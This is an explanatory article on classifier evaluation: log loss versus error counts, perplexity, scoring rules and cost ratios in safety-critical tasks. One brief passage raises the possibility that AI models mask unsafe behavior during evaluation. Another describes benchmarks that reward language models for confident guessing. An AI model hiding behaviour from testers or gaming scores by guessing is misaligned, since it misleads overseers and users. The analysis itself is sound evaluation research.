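# Why a classifier with lower average loss can still be the worse choice in safety-critical tasks

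## Three classifiers and the argument for the one with higher loss

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Examples include a spam filter and a model that predicts from a scan whether a tumor is malignant. Most modern classifiers are probabilistic, meaning that they output a probability for each class, and a person or another program then has to act on those probabilities. Safety-critical tasks often have just two classes, harmless and dangerous, and the dangerous one is rare.

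During training, developers usually compare classifiers by average log loss, which is lower when a classifier gives higher probability to the right answers. But a classifier that passes some dangerous cases as harmless can have a lower average loss than one that catches them all. When should a developer choose the classifier with the higher loss?

### From a score to a decision

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, describes classification as usually having two stages. A model scores each case, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. With two classes, the only score needed is the classifier's reported probability that the case is dangerous. The rule is a threshold above which the system flags cases as dangerous, passing the rest. Training does not fix the threshold, and an operator can move it later without changing the model.

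Decisions need not match classes one to one. In Ferrer's medical example, the classes are tumor and no tumor, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home, or do more tests. The last option suits patients whose scores are inconclusive.

A system with one threshold can make two kinds of error. It can miss a dangerous case by passing it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless case as dangerous. The error count is the number of wrong predictions at a given threshold, with all errors weighted equally. Accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right, carries the same information. A critical case is one where a mistake does serious harm.

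Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. It is easy to confuse with the score. A case that scores 0.001 gets the prediction "harmless" with confidence 0.999. If the case is dangerous, that prediction is a confident error.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines a real classifier of this kind. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 164 of them falsely. It did not flag the other 316, 20 of whom had cancer. That makes 184 errors and an accuracy of 79%, but neither figure shows that 20 of the errors were missed cancers,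 which are much worse than false alarms.

In the same study, ADNEX was also imperfectly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a tenth of cases that score 0.1 turn out to be dangerous. ADNEX's scores were too low overall for these women, who had 23% more malignant tumors than the sum of its probabilities. A developer can often fix this by recalibration, which replaces the scores with better-matched probabilities without changing the model itself.

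### Log loss

Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the true class, averaged over cases. For a dangerous case with score *s* the loss is −ln(*s*), and for a harmless one it is −ln(1 − *s*). Some values help to fix the scale:

| Probability given to the true class | Loss on that case |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 |
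| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 2.996 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 |

The loss on a single case grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true class approaches zero. Ferrer considers this heavy penalty on confident errors a strength, and gives the example of a system that occasionally reports a zero probability of tumor for a patient who has one. Ferrer writes that such a system probably should not be used in practice.

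Another advantage of log loss is that it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

All this makes log loss a natural measure for comparing finished classifiers as well as for training them, but researchers seldom use it for comparison. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated binary classifiers. At two of the three, ICML and FAccT, accuracy was the most common measure, appearing in more than half of the papers. Log loss appeared in fewer than 5%. Flores and colleagues observe that developers train on log loss but then often choose the final model by a measure with a fixed threshold. A comparison of classifiers therefore has to address both practices.

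### Classifiers A, B and C

Take 10,000 test cases, of which 100 are dangerous, and three classifiers that score them as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 harmless cases | all score 0.001 | all score 0.05 | 9,700 score 0.05, 200 score 0.95 |
| 100 dangerous cases | 90 score 0.999, 10 score 0.001 | all score 0.95 | all score 0.95 |
| Average log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0513 | 0.1102 |
| Misses at threshold 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
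| False alarms at threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Error count at threshold 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

A gives the true class a probability of 0.999 on 9,990 cases, for a combined loss of about 10. Its ten misses have a loss of 6.908 each, which adds about 69. The total is about 79 over 10,000 cases, an average of 0.0079. B gives the true class a probability of 0.95 every time, so its average loss is −ln(0.95), or 0.0513. C has the same loss of 0.0513 on each of 9,800 cases and a loss of 2.996 on each of its 200 false alarms, for a total of about 1,102 and an average of 0.1102.

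Log loss does penalize A's misses severely. Those ten cases out of 10,000 account for 87% of A's total loss. A still has the lower total because B is slightly unsure about every case. On each of the 9,990 cases that both classifiers get right, B's loss is about 0.05 higher than A's, which adds up to roughly 500. On the ten dangerous cases that A misses and B catches, B's loss is lower by only about 69 in total.

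Ferrer recommends dividing a system's log loss by that of the best system that ignores its input, which always reports the overall frequency of each class. In this example, that baseline gives every case a score of 0.01 and has a loss of 0.056. The ratio is 0.14 for A, 0.92 for B and 1.97 for C. Ferrer interprets a ratio above 1 to mean that a system is worse than the baseline, as C is here. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, C misses none of the 100 dangerous cases, while the baseline misses all of them because it flags nothing.

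Average log loss ranks the classifiers A, B, C from best to worst, while error count ranks them B, A, C. Only the count of misses puts both B and C ahead of A. Someone who distrusts log loss and switches to accuracy will prefer B (100%) to A (99.9%), as intended, but will reject C (98%).

Such reversals happen with real data too. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares a decision tree with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, on the Car Evaluation dataset. The tree was slightly more accurate, 0.9167 against 0.9039, but its log loss was 3.0035 against the forest's 0.3350. If the tree's correct predictions added almost nothing to its loss, its wrong predictions added about 36 each on average, which means that it gave the true class a probability of practically zero in those cases.

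That case differs from A and B, however, because the model with the higher loss made the confident errors, so its log loss was a sign of them. The tree got about one case in twelve wrong, whereas A gets one in a thousand wrong, too few for even very large penalties to raise its average loss above B's.

### Five premises for rejecting A

Van Calster and colleagues hold that statistical measures are essential to evaluating a model but cannot determine whether anyone should use it in practice. That decision also depends on how much harm the model's mistakes would do, which the case against A takes into account. Holland and Tanabe (2021) raise a related concern in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*. They describe the classical view of machine learning, in which "good" performance means a small average loss on test data, and list among its weaknesses that the best decisions on average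 may not withstand rare catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues that training a model for the average case can fail to control the probability of rare events that do great harm.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an excellent average can hide rare but severe failures, and that for a safety claim, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This applies directly to A, which is 99.9% accurate but whose errors are all dangerous.

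Spelled out, the argument for choosing B or C over A, despite their higher loss, needs five premises:

1. Average log loss does not settle which cases a classifier gets wrong.
2. The harm of mistakes differs from the weights that log loss implies.
3. Neither recalibration nor review can deal with A's errors.
4. Avoiding misses is worth the extra false alarms.
5. A clean test record on critical cases will hold in use.

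The premise about averages follows from arithmetic. Suppose A had caught all 100 dangerous cases, scoring each at 0.999, but had also given 0.999 to ten harmless ones. Its average log loss would be exactly the same, 0.0079, and it would still make ten errors. A developer who saw only those two figures could not tell ten false alarms from ten misses.

This matters only if ten misses are worse than ten false alarms, so the argument depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Log loss is 6.908 for a dangerous case with a score of 0.001, and the same for a harmless case with a score of 0.999. The error count also treats misses and false alarms equally. Flores and colleagues object to this equal weighting in accuracy, and give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to needless treatment that leaves a man with erectile dysfunction.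 Both harms are real, but few people would weigh them equally.

Keeping A and fixing its misses would be difficult, because the example deliberately gives A's ten missed cases the same score, 0.001, as all 9,900 harmless ones. A threshold low enough to flag the ten would flag all 10,000 cases, and recalibration would only move the whole group to another shared score. Sending doubtful cases for more tests, as in Ferrer's medical example, wouldn't help either if "doubtful" means a score somewhere in the middle, because A gives no such scores.

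Real classifiers are often easier to fix. On a breast cancer dataset, Liu and colleagues found that a random forest with 96.5% accuracy missed about 5% of the malignant cases, and they recommend tuning the threshold to miss fewer. If that works without causing too many false alarms, there is less reason to look for another classifier.

C avoids A's ten misses but, unlike B, raises false alarms. There are 200 of them, or twenty for each miss avoided. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. The 10% threshold for ADNEX implies that surgeons will accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each malignant tumor that gets the right one, so C's twenty would be too many. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for Van Calster and colleagues' model. A 5% threshold implies accepting up to 19 needless operations for each one that is needed, and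 a 40% threshold implies accepting up to 1.5.

The comparison so far uses 10,000 cases whose true classes the developer already knows. The reason to choose B or C is to classify later cases safely, and the evidence that they will is that each correctly classified all 100 dangerous cases among the 10,000. Liu and colleagues warn that models with excellent offline results can still fail after deployment because the test did not resemble real conditions, information leaked from the training data into the test, or the population changed. An easy dataset can also produce a perfect record. In one of their own results, a random forest found every case of the disease in a chronic kidney disease dataset, and they take this as a sign that the classes in that dataset were relatively easy to tell apart.

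Navaie raises the possibility that advanced AI models mask unsafe behavior during evaluation. If they do, a clean test record would be weak evidence of safety, no matter how many cases the test contained.

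## What average loss and error counts each leave out

Average log loss does not show which cases a classifier gets wrong. It is also a poor guide to how many it gets wrong, because small gains in confidence on easy cases can offset the loss from a misclassification.

### How much confidence offsets one miss

A miss with a score of 0.001 adds 6.908 to a classifier's total loss. Raising the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.999 on a case the classifier already gets right takes 0.0503 off the total. About 137 such improvements offset one miss, and none of them changes a decision at threshold 0.5.

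The exchange rate depends on how confident the classifier was to begin with:

| Probability of the true class, before and after | Loss saved per case | Cases needed to offset one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.405 | 17 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.095 | 72 |
| 0.95 to 0.999 | 0.050 | 137 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 763 |

Raising B's probability for the true class from 0.95 to 0.999 on all 10,000 cases would cut its total loss by about 503, enough to offset the loss from 72 misses. So a version of A would still have a lower average loss than B, 0.0507 against 0.0513, if it missed 72 of the 100 dangerous cases instead of ten, but not if it missed 73.

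Average loss also depends on how many easy cases are in the test set. Suppose the developer adds 4,000 more harmless cases, which are often easy to collect, and the classifiers score them as they score the existing ones. A classifier as confident as A could then miss all 100 dangerous cases and still have a lower average loss than B, even though the dangerous cases are the same as before.

The penalty for confident errors is unlimited, but it grows too slowly to prevent this: each tenfold fall in the score of a missed case adds only 2.303 to the loss. B would have the lower average only if A's ten misses had scores of about 10⁻²² or less. The decision tree that Liu and colleagues tested had a loss of about 36 on each wrong prediction. If each of A's misses had that loss, A's total would still be only about 370, against 513 for B.

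However, greater confidence in correct predictions can offset only a limited number of misses. A's 9,990 correct predictions have a combined loss of 10, so complete certainty on all of them would offset just one more miss. Catching one of the ten missed cases would lower A's total loss by about 9%. So if two classifiers are both as confident as A, the one with fewer misses will have the lower average loss.

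### What a low loss guarantees

A low loss does limit the number of errors. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, a wrong prediction means that the classifier gave the true class a probability of at most 0.5. Each error therefore adds at least −ln(0.5) = ln 2, or 0.693, to the total, and correct predictions cannot bring the total down. If *L* is the average log loss, it follows that

error rate ≤ *L* / ln 2.

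For the three classifiers, on 10,000 cases, this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0513 | 0.1102 |
| Most errors possible with that loss | 114 | 740 | 1,589 |
| Actual errors | 10 | 0 | 200 |

The limit is far above A's actual error count because A is so confident in its errors that each adds ten times the minimum loss for an error. B makes no errors, but its loss alone would allow up to 740.

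A's guarantee is the strongest of the three, but it still allows 114 errors, enough to miss all 100 dangerous cases. For example, a classifier could give every harmless case a score of 0.001, as A does, and every dangerous case a score of 0.499. At threshold 0.5 it would miss every dangerous case, but its average log loss would be 0.0079, the same as A's to four decimal places.

The average loss would have to be below 0.00007, less than a hundredth of A's, to rule out even one error on 10,000 cases. For a million cases, the limit would be a hundred times lower. Few classifiers will meet either limit on a task with any real uncertainty. Even B, which makes no mistakes, has an average loss 740 times the limit for 10,000 cases. The first premise therefore holds even for losses that look very low.

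A lower threshold reduces the number of misses that a given total loss allows. At a threshold of 0.1, which surgeons might use with ADNEX, a missed case has a score of at most 0.1 and so a loss of at least 2.303. A's total loss then allows at most 34 misses, and at a threshold of 0.01 at most 17. But a lower threshold also weakens the limit on false alarms. At a threshold of 0.1, a false alarm can have a loss as low as 0.105, so A's total loss would be compatible with 750 of them.

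A simpler remedy is to average the loss over the dangerous cases alone. A's average on those 100 cases is 0.692, while B's and C's are both 0.051. This reverses the ranking, and B's average alone implies that it misses at most seven of the cases at threshold 0.5. The measure also distinguishes A from the version with ten false alarms instead of ten misses, whose average loss on the dangerous cases would be 0.001. But the developer has to know in advance which cases are critical, and that is harder when they do not form a separate class.

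### Perplexity in language models

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each prediction is a classification with one class for each token in the model's vocabulary. Developers often compare models by perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average log loss, so ranking models by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by average log loss.

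Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can hide an error almost completely. The model in their proof has to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. The proof builds on an earlier result about a broad class of Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. In this class, changing one symbol in a long input barely changes the output probabilities, and the effect shrinks as the input gets longer.

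Suppose the model can confidently copy a very long string. If we flip one bit of the input, the model will still output the original string, so its copy will be wrong in one place. The loss on that bit may be large, but the proof assumes that the software keeps probabilities above zero, so the loss is finite and adds almost nothing to the average over a long enough string. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, its average loss on the altered string approaches zero as the length grows.

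Veličković and colleagues checked this on a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's general language model Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

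They also proved that the training signal from the failed string shrinks as the string gets longer, so more training on the average loss would do little to correct the error. The comparison of A and B doesn't show this problem, because the misses still account for most of A's loss.

The running example averages over separate cases and this one over the tokens of a single answer, but the arithmetic is the same, and so is the most obvious remedy. Veličković and colleagues discuss LongPPL, an alternative to perplexity that averages over far fewer tokens, so it can avoid diluting errors in this way. For a classifier, averaging over only the dangerous cases does the same.

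Averaging is only part of the trouble, because log loss also combines accuracy with confidence in a single number. To separate them, Veličković and colleagues consider a two-class model that has the same confidence *q* in every prediction and is right on a share *a* of cases. Its average loss is

*L* = −*a* ln(*q*) − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*).

All three classifiers in the running example fit this description. A has *q* = 0.999 and *a* = 0.999, B has *q* = 0.95 and *a* = 1, and C has *q* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.98. If confidence rises to a new value *q*′, the loss stays the same when accuracy is

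*a*′ = (*L* + ln(1 − *q*′)) / (ln(1 − *q*′) − ln(*q*′)).

If B's confidence rises to 0.999, the formula shows that its accuracy can fall from 100% to 99.27%, or 73 errors in 10,000 cases, before its average loss exceeds the original value. Veličković and colleagues call such regions an "unjustified free lunch", since an accurate model with low confidence can improve its perplexity by becoming more confident and less accurate.

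The same rise in confidence would have the opposite effect on C, raising its loss from 0.1102 to 0.139 without changing any of its decisions. C would need an accuracy of 98.4% to keep its loss at 0.1102, and it has only 98%. In general, log loss can favor a less accurate model if that model is more confident and both make few errors, or if it is less confident and errors are common. If a model is completely certain of every prediction, a single mistake makes its loss infinite.

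Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd number of ones, saving a version of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 training steps. On new strings of similar length, loss was a good guide to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 across the saved versions. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

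This is one small network on an artificial task, and the error is the opposite of the one in the running example. Selecting by log loss would have rejected a confident and more accurate model here, whereas between A and B it rejects the less confident one. But the change between the two sets of strings is relevant to any safety test, because log loss may rank models well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data, and a developer who sees only the results on familiar data would not know this.

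### When a wrong prediction scores better than a right one

With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, a correct prediction has a log loss of at most ln 2 and an incorrect one at least ln 2, so no individual incorrect prediction has a lower loss than a correct one. With three or more classes, an incorrect prediction can have a lower loss than a correct one.

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, give an example with three classes, of which the second is the true one. Two forecasts compare as follows:

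| Probabilities for the three classes | Most likely class | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, **0.34**, 0.33 | the true one | 1.08 | 0.653 |
| 0.51, **0.49**, 0 | a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.520 |

The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the truth. Lower is better for both measures, and both are lower for the forecast that gets the class wrong.

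Ahmadian and colleagues call a scoring rule superior if every right prediction scores better than every wrong one. They make log loss superior by adding a fixed penalty of ln *c* to each wrong prediction, where *c* is the number of classes.

A penalty smaller than ln *c* is enough, where *c* is the number of classes. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) derives the minimum from two extreme cases. A right prediction can have a log loss of almost ln *c*, when all the classes have nearly equal probabilities. A wrong prediction can have a log loss as low as about ln 2, when the true class has a probability just under one half and one other class has the rest. The penalty only has to close the gap between these two values, so any penalty above ln(*c*/2) is enough. That threshold is 0.41 for three classes, where ln *c* is 1.10, and 1.61 for ten classes, where ln *c* is 2.30. With two classes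 there is no gap, and log loss needs no penalty except to settle exact ties.

Log loss with a penalty for wrong predictions can stop being a strictly proper scoring rule if a tie for the highest probability counts as a right prediction whenever the true class is part of it. A forecaster who gives every class the same probability then never incurs the penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, this uninformative forecast scores better than an honest one. Ahmadian avoids the problem by breaking every tie with a fixed order of the classes, and proves that log loss with the penalty then remains strictly proper however large the penalty is.

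Whether a scoring rule should be superior is debatable. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that correct decisions matter most, which makes sense for a system that has to act on its most likely class. But the forecast of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 is right by a margin of only 0.01 and conveys almost no information. The forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 narrows three possibilities down to two, even though its top choice is wrong. A doctor who can order another test before choosing a treatment might well prefer the second forecast.

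Superiority does not solve the problem with A and B. That example has only two classes, so log loss already scores every right prediction better than every wrong one, and A still has the better average. To put B ahead, the penalty for each error would have to exceed 43, more than sixty times the ln 2 that the 2024 formula would give for two classes. C would stay last at any penalty because it makes the most errors. A very large penalty ranks the classifiers by error count, in the order B, A, C.

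Ahmadian and colleagues report that their penalized rules help developers choose models with higher F1 scores (a measure of classification quality). But Ahmadian found that the released code for the penalized Brier score applies a much larger penalty than the published formula does. With the code's version, models are ranked almost as they would be by a plain count of errors.

Ahmadian then ran a new experiment on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. Some versions of the task had less training data, wrong labels or both. Ahmadian trained the models on ordinary log loss and used the penalty only to choose which saved version of each model to keep. In the four versions hard enough to be informative, the average F1 score was 0.626 with plain log loss, 0.641 with the minimum penalty, 0.648 with the published one and 0.653 with a penalty of 50. But calibration error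 also rose, from 0.176 to 0.248.

These averages do not establish that larger penalties select better models. Across all eight versions of the task, the published penalty beat one just above the minimum by 0.0034 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0011 to 0.0078. A test that treated 90 pairs of results as independent would have found a significant difference, but many of those pairs came from the same training run. On another dataset with 47 classes, larger penalties brought no improvement.

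The experiment also cannot show whether superiority made any difference. Ahmadian had planned to compare the penalized rules with a mixture of Brier score and error rate that was supposed to lack superiority. But the mixture turned out to be one of the penalized rules multiplied by a constant, so it was also superior at every weight tested above zero. Selecting models directly by error rate worked as well as the heaviest penalties, which suggests that a developer who wants fewer errors can use error rate alone.

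### What an error count leaves out

Counting errors never ranks a wrong prediction above a right one, but the count depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier that gives every dangerous case a score of 0.499 makes 100 errors, and so does the baseline that gives every case a score of 0.01. Both are 99% accurate, although the first separates the two classes perfectly and the second cannot tell them apart at all.

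Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would remove all 100 of the first classifier's errors, whereas the baseline could catch dangerous cases only by flagging every case. This difference does appear in log loss, which is 0.0079 for the first classifier and 0.056 for the baseline. A developer who looked only at accuracy could discard a classifier that just needed a different threshold.

The error count also leaves out how narrowly a classifier gets a case right. Suppose that B gave its 100 dangerous cases a score of 0.501 instead of 0.95. It would still make no errors, but a slight change in the scores, from a different scanner for example, could turn all 100 into misses. B's average log loss would rise only from 0.0513 to 0.0577, while its loss on the dangerous cases alone would rise from 0.051 to 0.691. That is nearly the same as A's loss on those cases, even though A misses ten of them and this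 version of B misses none, so it is best to report the number of misses alongside the loss.

### The incentive to guess

Because an error count ignores confidence, it does not, unlike log loss, penalize a classifier for overstating its certainty. Suppose a case is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The classifier's expected number of errors is one half whatever probability of danger it reports, but its expected log loss is 0.69 if it reports 0.5 and 3.45 if it reports 0.999.

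The incentive is worse when a system can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

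*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten influential tests and finds that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench may still favor guessing, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to unhelpful answers, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to fair answers that contain factual errors.

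SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, shows how much this can distort a comparison. Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models on it:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the question stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. The original gap in accuracy therefore reflected how often each model guessed, and is not evidence that o4-mini has more knowledge.

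The same incentive can discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method on four models, having each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. They compared accuracy with a score equal to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Right minus wrong without it | Right minus wrong with it |
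|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The method withheld some right answers, which lowered every model's accuracy, but it withheld more wrong ones, which raised every model's other score. A developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would have to leave the method out.

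Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, even though the question included the penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

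Some public rankings already penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. At launch, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first overall because it abstained more often when it lacked the right answer.

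Different models still led on the two measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of answers right and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The published figures imply that Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon overtakes Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer is about half the credit for a right one.

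A model can guess less often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. A ranking by accuracy alone would not reflect this improvement. The hallucination rate cannot replace accuracy, however, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

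Even a score that penalizes wrong answers gives them all the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The right penalty depends on what people will do with the answer, so a single benchmark cannot set it for every use.

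## How the costs of mistakes change which classifier is better

With two classes, the relative cost of mistakes is a single number, the cost ratio *r*, which is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. At a ratio of 50, avoiding one miss is worth accepting up to 50 extra false alarms. In a comparison of classifiers, the ratio affects both the total cost of a given set of mistakes and the threshold that a sensible user would choose.

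### The best threshold

Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss cost *r*, and a correct decision cost nothing. If a case has probability *p* of being dangerous, flagging it costs 1 − *p* on average, and passing it costs *pr*. Flagging is cheaper when *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above

*c* = 1/(1 + *r*).

If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is therefore *c*.

| Cost ratio *r* | Best threshold *c* |
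|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

The formula resembles one that meteorologists have used for a century. In a model that Flores and colleagues trace to a 1922 paper on weather warnings, precautions cost *C* whether or not a storm comes, and a storm without precautions costs *L*. The best threshold is *C*/*L*. If precautions cost 1 and prevent a loss of 20, they are worth taking when the chance of a storm is above 5%. A miss then costs 19 more than precautions would have, so *r* is 19 and the two formulas agree.

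Accuracy, which counts all errors equally, is the special case in which *r* is 1.

### What the mistakes of A, B and C cost

Suppose first that all three classifiers use a threshold of 0.5. On the 10,000 test cases, A's ten misses cost 10*r*, C's 200 false alarms cost 200, and B costs nothing because it makes no mistakes. C has a lower total cost than A when *r* is above 20.

Dividing these totals by 10,000 gives the expected cost, which is the average cost of mistakes per case. According to Ferrer, every course in statistical learning introduces this measure, but few researchers outside speech processing use it. Ferrer recommends dividing it, like log loss, by the value for the best system that ignores its input. In the example, such a system either flags nothing, at a total cost of 100*r*, or flags everything, at a total cost of 9,900. For any *r* up to 99, flagging nothing costs no more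 than flagging everything, and A costs a tenth as much as flagging nothing. C costs 2/*r* times as much as flagging nothing, so it's worse than having no classifier when *r* is below 2.

The break-even point also depends on how common dangerous cases are. Ferrer notes that developers can calculate expected cost using the class frequencies they expect after deployment instead of those in the test set. If only one case in 1,000 were dangerous, and both classifiers kept the same error rates within each class, then in every 10,000 cases A would miss one dangerous case and C would raise about 202 false alarms. C would then have the lower expected cost only for cost ratios above 202.

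Some researchers deal with rare classes by averaging the error rates of the two classes, which puts B (0%) and C (1%) ahead of A (5%). But Ferrer shows that this "balanced" error rate is an expected cost in which the cost of an error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the true class. The test set has 99 harmless cases for each dangerous one, so a miss is treated as 99 times as costly as a false alarm. Adding another 9,900 harmless cases would double that ratio without changing the harm a miss does.

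A threshold of 0.5 is best only when *r* is 1, however. Users who take the scores at face value will lower the threshold to 1/(1 + *r*) as the stakes rise, and the costs then look very different:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 190 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 200 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
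| 100 | 0.0099 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.00099 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Once *r* exceeds 19, the threshold is below 0.05, and B and C flag every case. A flags only 90 cases until *r* exceeds 999. At a cost ratio of 100, the total cost is 9,900 with B or C and 1,000 with A. High stakes alone therefore do not make the cautious classifier better, since A is better here for nearly every cost ratio between 19 and 990.

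B does so badly because a score of 0.05 should mean that one case in twenty is dangerous, but none of the 9,900 cases with that score is. Someone who knew this could keep the threshold at 0.5 or recalibrate the scores, and B would again make no mistakes.

C depends even more on such a correction. When *r* is 19 or less, A's ten misses cost less than C's 200 false alarms, and when *r* is higher, C flags everything. If the predicted probabilities are taken at face value, C is cheaper than A only for cost ratios between 990 and 999, and then by less than 1%. C is cheaper above a ratio of 20 only if the threshold stays well above the one the formula gives for those ratios.

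### Log loss as a total over all cost ratios

Log loss does not assume any particular cost ratio. It adds up the costs at all of them, with a weight for each. To put the costs on one scale, let a false alarm cost *c* and a miss 1 − *c*. The ratio between them is still *r*, and they always add up to 1. If *R*(*c*) is the expected cost on this scale for users whose threshold is *c*, then

average log loss = ∫₀¹ *R*(*c*) / (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c*.

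To prove this for a dangerous case with score *s*, note that users miss it if their threshold is *s* or higher, at a cost of 1 − *c*. The weighted total is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c* = ∫ₛ¹ d*c*/*c* = −ln(*s*),

which is the log loss on that case. For a harmless case, the same calculation with false alarms at thresholds below *s* gives −ln(1 − *s*).

The Brier score has a similar formula, with a weight of 2 at every threshold. For a dangerous case, the integral of 2(1 − *c*) from *s* to 1 is (1 − *s*)², the squared error of the score. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) also gives the weight as 2. Flores and colleagues state the theorem with a weight of 1, although their proof ends with a factor of 2. The version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for both classes is twice as large, so its weight is 4. These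 constant factors do not affect which classifier ranks higher.

Log loss gives every tenfold range of the cost ratio *r* the same weight, so ratios from 100 to 1,000 count as much as ratios from 1 to 10. The Brier score puts half of its weight on ratios between 1/3 and 3, and only 5% on ratios above 19.

The integral also shows which users account for each classifier's log loss:

| Thresholds | Cost ratios | A | B | C |
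|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Above 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 19 to 999 | 0.0039 | 0.0498 | 0.0498 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 1/19 to 19 | 0.0029 | 0 | 0.0589 |
| Above 0.95 | Below 1/19 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
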